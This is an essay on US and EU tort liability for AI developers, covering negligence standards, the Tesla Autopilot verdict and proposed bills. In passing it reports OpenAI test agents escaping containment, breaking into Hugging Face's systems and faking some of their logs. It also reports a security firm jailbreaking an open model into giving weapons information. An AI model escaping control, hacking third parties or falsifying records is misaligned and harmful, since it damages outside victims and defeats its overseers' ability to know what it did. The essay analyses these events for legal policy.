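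If it averts a 1-in-100 chance, it is worth $5 million, and leaving it out is negligent:

$500 million ÷ 100 = $5 million

The answer changes at 1 in 250, where the safeguard is worth exactly what it costs.

Carmakers can estimate such probabilities from millions of earlier journeys, but nobody knows them for a new AI model. Two honest experts might put the chance of the accident at 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50, which would make a safeguard that costs $2 million worth either $250,000 or $10 million. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so the company wins if the jury cannot choose between the two estimates. The accident itself proves only that the chance was not zero. The best evidence is often the developer's own test results, which a plaintiff can usually get only in discovery. Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, would avoid the problem by making developers pay for some harms without proof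 of fault.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually just tell them to consider what a reasonable person would have done. But the formula helps to explain why Walters's argument was so weak. The precaution he proposed, keeping ChatGPT off the market, would have deprived OpenAI of its main product and every user of its benefits. A much less burdensome precaution would have been to stop ChatGPT from summarizing a document right after displaying a message that it could not open it. Walters would have needed evidence that OpenAI could have done this in 2023 without making ChatGPT much less useful, and even with that evidence he would have lost for lack of damage.

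### Choi's proposal to use professional norms

Walters needed a standard to measure OpenAI against. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that courts looking for such a standard should focus on the people who design, test and maintain a model rather than on the model's technical features.

Under the ordinary standard, a court decides what developers should do, regardless of what they usually do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, the court held tugboat owners liable for failing to supply working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though most owners did not supply radios. Choi thinks this standard works badly where experts disagree deeply about good practice, as software engineers have for decades. The AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves the choice of measures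 and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure risk reliably, so it does not settle such disagreements.

Choi suggests courts could instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors and lawyers, by the customs of the profession. A doctor is liable for departing from established practice, but where there are competing schools of thought, following a recognized minority school is enough. He argues this would leave room for different approaches to safety while forcing experts to explain in court what developers actually do. Courts could also condemn obviously unacceptable practices without expert testimony. He recommends compiling lists of the worst AI practices, as public bodies have begun to do in cybersecurity.

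Treating developers as professionals might help Hugging Face with the rule against recovering purely economic loss, which Choi notes does not apply to professional malpractice. However, malpractice claims usually belong to the professional's own clients, and Hugging Face was not a client of OpenAI when the agents broke in.

The main weakness of Choi's proposal is that the few companies that build the most capable models could set the custom themselves. One hospital cannot easily do this in medicine, which has licensing boards and many thousands of independent practitioners. If the AI companies all tested their models too little, a court following custom would have to accept it, whereas a court following *The T.J. Hooper* would not. Custom would be most useful against a company that skipped tests its competitors run. Choi says only that the professional standard is "arguably" a better fit,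 and he sees some hope for a shared standard because developers are few and use similar methods.

### The Autopilot crash

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer within a lane and adjust the car's speed, but the driver still had to watch the road. The software limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

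According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car recorded detecting the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The two sides disagreed over whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes.

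McGee's statements helped both sides. He told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking," and he accepted that driving safely was his job. But he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for product liability and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of misrepresentation and defective manufacture before trial, but let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. She reasoned that the alleged defects could have been a "substantial factor" in the injuries even though McGee had driven carelessly (Stempel, 2025).

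Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes two main criticisms of the design. The first is that the software let McGee use automatic steering on a country road with a stop sign, although the owner's manual limited it to highways and limited-access roads. The second is that Tesla did too little to make drivers pay attention. A driver who ignored enough warnings received a "strikeout," which turned Autopilot off, but could turn it back on by shifting into park and then drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

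A longer lockout is a much better precaution to propose than Walters's. It would have required a software change and annoyed some drivers, but Tesla could have kept selling Autopilot. Tesla's records, which showed one driver repeatedly ignoring the road, also gave the jury some idea of the risk.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury set the compensatory damages at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla therefore owed about $42.6 million in compensation:

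0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, and calls the verdict the first major win against the company in a wrongful-death case over Autopilot.

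It helped the plaintiffs that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who bore 67% of the blame would have recovered nothing.

Tesla's marketing probably helped the plaintiffs too. A 2016 commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons," and chief executive Elon Musk had predicted that owners would soon be able to sleep while their cars drove. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by defense lawyers, attributes the plaintiffs' success to combining such messages with criticism of the design. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. The marketing was therefore better evidence of Tesla's attitude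 to risk, which matters for punitive damages, than of what caused the crash.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence had "more than supported" it (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which several business groups filed in support of Tesla, argues that the jury judged a 2019 car with hindsight. According to the brief, the plaintiffs wanted limits on where Autopilot works, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It argues that none of these features was customary in 2019 and that the extra braking might have made cars stop suddenly for dangers that did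 not exist. It adds that Tesla could have reduced its risk of liability by offering no driver assistance, even though such systems can save lives.

The argument about braking is serious, because a safeguard that causes other crashes has a high burden under Hand's formula. The argument about custom is weaker for the other two features. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a system with a driver-facing camera and limits on where it worked, so both were clearly possible. The worry about discouraging safety technology is also less persuasive because the plaintiffs objected to Tesla letting people use driver assistance on unsuitable roads without paying attention, not to driver assistance in general.

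Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sided with Tesla. On 9 July 2026, with support from Alabama and Georgia, he asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Five weeks earlier, he had sued OpenAI, partly for product liability.

The punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the total, are the most vulnerable part. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The business groups say she should have used only Tesla's share, which would allow about $128 million and reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. Tesla also says the two sides agreed to such a limit before trial, but the plaintiffs read the agreement differently, according to Michigan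 Public (2025).

The appeals court could also cancel the punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of a driver killed while using Autopilot seek punitive damages, because the system met industry and regulatory standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misuse. A federal court applying Florida law normally follows such a decision unless it thinks the state's Supreme Court would disagree. If the court cancelled the punitive damages but upheld the finding of liability, Tesla would still owe $42.6 million. The appeal appears to have still been pending in early December 2026, more than seven years after the crash.

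### Why the Tesla case was easier to win

The Miami plaintiffs sued over a death and a serious injury, losses that courts readily compensate, whereas Walters had no such losses. But physical injury alone does not explain the result, because the families suing OpenAI over suicides and killings have suffered equally grave losses.

The crash data was a bigger advantage. The car's records showed its speed, the driver's use of the accelerator and the objects the car had detected, so the experts could argue about a known sequence of events. Chat logs can provide a similar record when a user dies, and OpenAI has logs of its escaped agents, although the agents faked some of them. Tesla controlled much of the crash data, as AI companies control theirs, and according to Marquette Law School, there were suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted some of it.

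Tesla's records of McGee's strikeouts may give other plaintiffs a useful comparison, because Tesla knew that a particular customer kept misusing its product and let him continue. The Tumbler Ridge families make a similar accusation about the account that OpenAI flagged and banned before the user opened another. Their case is harder because the Tumbler Ridge killer acted deliberately, while McGee was only careless.

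Tesla also could not use two of OpenAI's usual defenses, because a car is plainly a product and steering it is not speech. The plaintiffs could therefore challenge the design directly.

Cars also have a specialist federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It can order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. In December 2023, after the agency investigated Autopilot for more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on drivers' attention. No federal agency has comparable powers over general-purpose AI models. A regulator that collects reports from every manufacturer can estimate how often a system fails, the number missing from Hand's formula.

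But the regulator contributed little to this verdict. The reporting rule and the recall both came after the 2019 crash, and the most important evidence against Tesla came from the car, its driver and the plaintiffs' experts. Regulation can also help manufacturers, who can cite their compliance as a defense, as Tesla did in *Banner*. That defense is only partial, because under federal law meeting a vehicle safety standard does not exempt a company from an ordinary injury claim. The jury's award was also much larger than any fine the agency was likely to impose. According to the business groups' brief, the maximum civil penalty for a related series of safety violations is $105 million, less than half the verdict.

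### Inferring fault without opening the black box

Experts could explain how Autopilot's warnings and lockouts worked, but nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer. Drexel law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts do not always need to "pierce the black box" to assign liability. She would let them infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light.

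The idea dates back at least to *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse and hit a man in the street. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court allowed his claim because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses when people are careful. American courts usually let a jury infer that the defendant was careless if that kind of accident rarely happens without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. The jury can still decide that the defendant was careful.

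The rule suits a car that runs a red light, because a competent driver, human or not, would have stopped. But every chatbot makes some false statements however careful its developer is, so a single one does not suggest carelessness, and Walters would have lost even with the inference. Agents that escape from a test fall between these two cases. The developer alone controls the test, which favors the inference, but OpenAI's agents used a software flaw that nobody had known about. Too few companies have run such tests for anyone to know how often a careful company would lose control of its agents.

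An inference can also be wrong. In July 2026 federal investigators reported that the driver of a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by pushing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Someone who knew only that the car had Autopilot might have blamed the software. A company whose data show what happened can use them to rebut the inference, so the rule gives companies a reason to keep good records and produce them.

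Some courts are reluctant to let a claim proceed without expert evidence. A driver in New York said that a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of her Tesla, but a federal judge ruled against her because she had no expert, holding that claims about complex vehicle software require one (Insurance Journal, 2026). In November 2026, a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial over a motorcycle accident because the judge had told jurors they could infer the rider's negligence unless he proved otherwise (Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*). Lior's approach also lets a jury infer fault, but it doesn't require the company to disprove it. A plaintiff who relies on this approach would still be wise to hire an expert, since a company like OpenAI will bring one.

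## The AI LEAD Act and other bills to make developers liable

The AI LEAD Act would write an inference much like Lior's into federal law. It would also classify every AI system as a product, whereas courts now decide case by case whether a system is one. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, the same month Megan Garcia and other parents testified to a Senate committee about chatbots. Members of Congress proposed more liability bills after AI agents began breaking into other organizations' computers in 2026. None had become law by early December 2026.

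### AI systems as products

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would cover any software that uses machine learning or other computational methods to make or support predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. ChatGPT and Autopilot clearly qualify, and a spam filter probably does too. Unlike SB 53, the bill has no threshold for computing power, so it would also apply to a student who publishes a small model.

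A system's "design" includes the choice of training data, the training and testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear. A developer therefore could not exclude a dangerous ability from the design by showing that nobody had planned it.

A developer would owe damages to someone its system harmed if that person proved any one of the following:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
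- The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The developer made a definite promise about the system, and the system did not live up to it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the developer took "all possible care."

The person would also have to prove that the carelessness, broken promise or defect was a proximate cause of the harm.

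The rules on careless design and poor warnings are close to ordinary negligence. Someone who alleges careless design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative was available, as many states already require, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable." Liability for a dangerous defect goes further because it is strict, meaning that it applies even if the developer took reasonable care. The rule about alternative designs mentions only claims of careless design, so plaintiffs suing over a dangerous defect would argue that they don't have to propose a better design. A judge might require one anyway, because all chatbots sometimes invent facts and, without a test like this, developers might have to pay for every mistake, a result that Judge Cason refused to accept in *Walters*.

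In a careless-design case, a court could infer that a defect caused the harm without proof of what the defect was, if that kind of incident ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. Many states already allow this inference for ordinary products, so the main change would be extending it to all AI software.

A system that violated a safety statute or regulation would automatically count as defective for the risks the rule addressed, but complying with the rule would only be evidence in the developer's favor. SB 53 might not count as such a rule, because it mostly governs what companies publish and report rather than how a product works.

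### Deployers, contracts and the right to sue

Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who says it is unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they tell a model to do. The AI LEAD Act would settle part of this by treating a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it.

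Suppose a pharmacy chain offers the chatbot that told a man to take ten times his dose of heart medicine. If the chain used the chatbot as the developer intended, it could get itself dismissed from the man's lawsuit, as long as the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of US courts, the chain might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money.

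This addresses much of Arnold's worry that victims will sue the nearer and less powerful company. The bill would also stop developers from pushing the cost onto deployers through contracts that waive the deployer's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit the developer's liability. The same ban would apply to the terms users accept when they sign up.

The ban is less certain to defeat an arbitration clause, because the bill never mentions arbitration. Such a clause does keep disputes out of court, but a 1925 federal law favors arbitration. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though a consumer statute told customers they had a right to sue and forbade waivers. Congress could remove the doubt by naming arbitration explicitly, as it did in 2022 for claims of sexual assault and harassment.

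Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. Plaintiffs could recover legal fees as well as damages, which matters in cases that need expensive experts. They would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and this period would not run while the victim was under 18. The act would also cover harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the suit was filed afterward, although companies would probably challenge strict liability for past conduct as unfair under the Constitution.

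The act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. California's AB 316 would therefore probably remain in force, and plaintiffs could still bring claims under state law.

### A suicide claim under the act

If the Raines could use the act against OpenAI, the company could no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm would also help it less, because strict liability would cover misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. The company would also find it harder to argue that the danger was too obvious to need a warning, because the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.

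The act would do little to solve the problem of causation. It requires proximate cause without defining it, so OpenAI could still argue that Adam's death was his own act, or that his illness would have led to his death even without ChatGPT. The inference of a defect would not help the family, because suicides do not ordinarily result from defective software.

The free-speech defense would also remain. One of the bill's findings describes its rules as "without implicating expressive speech," but a congressional finding cannot settle the constitutional question. The bill also leaves Section 230 unchanged, and OpenAI could raise that defense against both federal and state claims.

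The Raines would therefore gain little, especially since California may already require a product's maker to justify a design that caused an injury. A family in a state whose courts treat software as a service would gain much more.

### The Hugging Face breach under the act

Hugging Face's negligence claim would face the rule against recovering purely economic loss. The AI LEAD Act would avoid that rule because it defines harm to include financial injury. It would also avoid the main difficulty with the hacking law, since a developer can be liable under the act without intending harm. How OpenAI ran the tests would count as part of the system's design.

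But the act was written for products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI had done neither with its research model. Strict liability applies only to a defect present "at the time of sale or distribution," so it could not cover this model. A claim of careless design has the same problem, because Hugging Face would have to show that a better design was available at that time. Hugging Face could reply that the basic duty of reasonable care does not depend on a sale, and a court would have to decide which reading to follow.

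Hugging Face probably could not sue under the act, because the list of those who may sue includes individuals but not companies. The omission may be a mistake, since the bill's findings mention harm to businesses and its definition of "claimant" includes them, but a judge would probably still follow the list. An attorney general could seek a court order against OpenAI, but Hugging Face would have to rely on state law to recover its own losses.

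Congress could fix both problems fairly easily by letting any injured person or company sue and by extending the rules on defects to systems that developers use only internally.

### Three other proposals

The other proposals use different mechanisms, and would help different victims.

| Proposal | Main change | Who would benefit most | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Creates a federal product liability claim | People injured by an AI product | Not enacted; sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 |
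| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Extends the federal hacking law to developers and operators of AI agents | Prosecutors and victims of hacking | Not enacted; announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | People harmed by an AI system they were not using | Not enacted; draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| Liability part of Blackburn's AI bill | Adds product liability claims and a duty of care for chatbot developers, and repeals Section 230 | Chatbot users, especially children | Not enacted; discussion draft released in March 2026 |

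Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Durbin retires then, so Hawley will need another Democratic partner for the AI LEAD Act.

Hawley's bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes its terms. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it had not put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Both the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring charges, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

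The new offense would remove the need to prove intent, which makes a CFAA conviction of OpenAI unlikely. OpenAI plainly knew that its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the trial would be about whether OpenAI's containment was reasonable. Hugging Face could probably sue too, since the CFAA's civil provision already protects companies. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so prosecutors could use the new offense only for breaches that happen after it becomes law.

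Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's plan, just before the announcement, as liability for "reckless" design. Unlike carelessness, which covers risks a person should have known about, recklessness requires knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Congress rarely makes carelessness alone a serious crime, and a bill that threatened engineers with prison for an honest oversight would meet strong opposition. A bill would be easier to defend if it allowed civil claims for carelessness but reserved criminal penalties for recklessness.

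*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybercrime policy unit, would not rely on the CFAA "as the statute exists today." He also doubts that an amendment would help, since hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet that objection by making it a crime to recklessly release any software that breaks into computers, whether or not it uses AI. But the offense would then cover more people, and security researchers have long complained that the CFAA already covers too many.

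Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, told Johnson that a new law may be less necessary than it looks, because after several breaches no developer can claim not to know what its agents might do. A developer's knowledge that agents sometimes escape is good evidence of recklessness, but does not show that the developer knew a particular test would end in a break-in.

It is also unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported only that they planned to. The bill is separate from the similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on the day OpenAI admitted its role in the breach.

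*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, designed the CLAIM Act for third parties. Hugging Face, Suzanne Adams's estate and Tiru Chabba's widow are all third parties, and it already helps them that they never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use. The act would help them more if it gave developers a duty to people other than their users and allowed damages for purely financial losses. It would change little if it only confirmed their right to bring a negligence claim.

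Trahan had also worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a June draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress suspended those laws, a federal right to sue would matter more.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included liability in a much longer bill on national AI policy. Its product liability claims closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. It would also require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The bill would help the Raines by repealing Section 230, a defense that the AI LEAD Act leaves in place. But repeal would also expose forums, review sites and social networks to suits over what their users post, so it would draw opposition from many companies with no stake in chatbots. A narrower clause stating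 that Section 230 does not cover text written by a company's own model would help the Raines just as much.

### The September hearing

Hawley argued for liability on 30 September 2026, at a hearing of the Senate subcommittee he chairs. Witnesses included Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, both of which test AI models for dangerous behavior. Sam Altman declined an invitation, which OpenAI said had arrived only the previous Friday.

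Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product, and that a developer who makes one recklessly should pay if it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room. The day before, AI executives had signed the White House's safety pledge, which President Trump called "morally binding." Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, thought there was growing agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Ohm told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the Hugging Face breach, the result would read like a confession. The comparison shows how odd the law looks to the victim, but it doesn't address the problem of intent.

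Ohm praised judge-made tort law as flexible enough for new situations, a view close to that of Bessent and Sacks, but unlike them he wanted Congress to add to it. LaCasse reports that he proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents, and a right for consumers to sue under the CFAA when an AI agent attacks. Victims of hacking can already sue under the CFAA, so this right would help them mainly if it removed the need to prove intentional access.

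Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans were more worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States must stay competitive, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said it must keep innovating to avoid falling behind. Lawsuits cost money and could delay a release, but within the United States, the AI LEAD Act might favor American developers. A foreign developer would have to appoint someone in the country to receive lawsuits before it could offer a product there. If the developer still could not be made to pay, its American customers could be liable in its place, which would give a hospital, for example, a good reason to choose a domestic model.

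The same rule could hurt small American developers. A company with $2 million cannot pay a $20 million judgment, so its customers might have to pay the rest. That risk might lead them to choose OpenAI or Google even if the smaller company's product was just as safe. Congress could exempt small developers, but a person injured by a small company's chatbot needs compensation as much as one injured by a large company's. Compulsory insurance would protect both the victim and the customer, though a start-up might find it expensive.

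Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into these bills. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen cyber defense and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the models are more likely to weaken both. Mindgard, a British security company, got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

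The AI LEAD Act would not ban open models, but it could make their developers liable for what other people do with them. The bill exempts a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's "substantial modification," but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. People in the industry know that users strip the safeguards from open models, so a court could find that the developer had anticipated it. A university that published a model for free would then face the same strict liability as a company that sold one. The Hawley–Murphy bill raises a related problem, because a court would have to decide what safeguards are "reasonable" when any user can remove them.

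### Easing the proof of causation

None of these bills clearly solves the problem that defeats many families, which is proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. One possible remedy is a rebuttable presumption, under which the plaintiff proves certain other facts and the court then assumes causation unless the company disproves it. Congress used this approach in a 1986 law on vaccine injuries. Under that law, a person who develops a listed condition within a set time after a listed vaccine usually does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

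The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, uses presumptions more broadly. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If the complexity of the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the company can then try to rebut it.

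Hugging Face would do no better under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and does not cover purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate law to make causation easier to prove in AI negligence cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A presumption of causation is most useful when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. If a company had deleted a dead teenager's chats, for instance, the company would lose under a presumption, whereas the family might lose under ordinary rules. A presumption is less useful when the evidence favors the company. In the earlier example, a companion app caused 100 of 300 deaths among its users. Even if the court presumed causation, the company could cite those figures to show a two-in-three chance that a particular user would have died anyway, and it would win.

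Proportional liability would handle that case better. The company would pay every family a share of its loss equal to the chance that the app was responsible. If a court valued each death at $3 million, each family would receive $1 million:

$3 million × 1/3 = $1 million

The company would pay $300 million in total, which is exactly the value of the 100 deaths it caused:

300 × $1 million = 100 × $3 million

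It would then have the right financial incentive to make the app safer. But 200 families would receive money for deaths the app did not cause, and the other 100 would receive a third of what they lost. Courts would also need reliable figures on how much the app raised the risk, and nobody yet has them for chatbots. Many American courts already allow something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival, but they have mostly confined it to medical cases.

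### Proposals to protect developers

Some legislators want to limit developers' liability instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from civil suits over mistakes their AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of how it trained and tested the model and what instructions govern the model's behavior. The bill would not protect developers who act recklessly or commit deliberate misconduct. It had not become law by early December 2026, and Lummis, like Durbin, leaves the Senate in January 2027.

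The argument for the RISE Act is that a doctor can check an answer before acting on it, and can check it better if the developer must disclose the model's weaknesses. If a doctor passed on the tenfold dose without checking it, the patient would probably sue the doctor and might be fully compensated. But even a careful doctor would miss some errors, and then the patient might recover nothing from anyone. The shield would not have applied to the man with the heart medicine, because he asked the chatbot himself.

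SB 3444, an Illinois bill from 2026, would have limited the liability of developers of the most capable AI models for incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had published safety and transparency reports would have been liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires incident reports and outside audits.

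A safe harbor protects companies from liability if they meet a stated standard. This gives them a reason to meet it, which can improve safety if the standard is demanding. SB 3444's main requirement was that developers publish documents, which would have cost them very little compared with the liability they would have escaped.

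## Gabriel Weil's proposal for strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, proposes nearly the opposite of a safe harbor. He thinks developers should pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful, and sometimes for much worse harm that their systems could have caused. Like Bessent and Sacks, he would make liability the main tool of AI safety, but he thinks existing law is too weak for that. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to the law. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (Harvard Law School, 2026), the notice of a talk he gave in February, lists the parts of his plan as strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

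### The risk that remains after reasonable care

A company that trains a powerful model puts outsiders at risk, and it will probably take too much risk if it doesn't have to pay for it. Negligence law makes the company pay only when it was careless, and Weil thinks courts define carelessness narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or a smaller car would have done. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests and safety training, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

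Suppose a developer takes every precaution that its competitors take, and its model still does $50 million of damage to outsiders each year. Under negligence law the developer would probably owe nothing, so it has little financial reason to look for better safeguards. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would spend $20 million a year on research that halved the damage, because it would save $25 million in compensation. Weil thinks this incentive is especially important for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable, and the usual precautions may not be enough.

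Weil may exaggerate how narrow negligence is. Courts can find a whole industry's custom negligent, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. But a plaintiff cannot point to a better precaution if nobody has invented it yet.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American law already imposes strict liability on people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could extend this doctrine to training and deploying AI systems that are unpredictable and hard to control. Under the test he quotes, the activity must be uncommon and create a "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

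Whether AI is uncommon depends on how a court describes the activity. Using a chatbot is very common, but only a few companies train the most capable models.

Developers who use the reasonable-care part of the test to contest strict liability risk strengthening a negligence claim against them. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable after a toxic liquid leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could likewise argue that ordinary care could have stopped its escaped agents, but that would help anyone suing it for negligence.

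The doctrine also normally covers only physical harm, and only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If courts thought frontier AI abnormally dangerous because models might escape or help someone build a weapon, the man who took ten times his dose of heart medicine would probably still have to prove negligence or a defect. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts typically decline to impose strict liability of this kind on manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. The doctrine therefore applies more readily to a model that escapes during a developer's own test than to harm done with a model that someone else has downloaded.

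### Harms too large for any company to pay

Strict liability gives a company the right incentive only if it can pay for the harm. Weil points out that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets any larger. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average cost to the public is $1 billion:

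$1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

But the developer's owners can lose only the $100 billion that the company is worth, so their average cost is $100 million:

$100 billion ÷ 1,000 = $100 million

AI companies bear only a tenth of the risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible, such as human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue.

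Weil's solution is to make developers pay for this risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that revealed the same danger. Suppose an AI failure causes a $1 million loss, and 1 in 10,000 failures of that kind would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected unpayable harm is $100 million per failure:

$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million

The developer would therefore owe $1 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages, 100 times the actual loss. Over 10,000 such failures, it could expect one catastrophe and would pay about $1 trillion, which is what that catastrophe would cost. Each payment would be small enough to collect.

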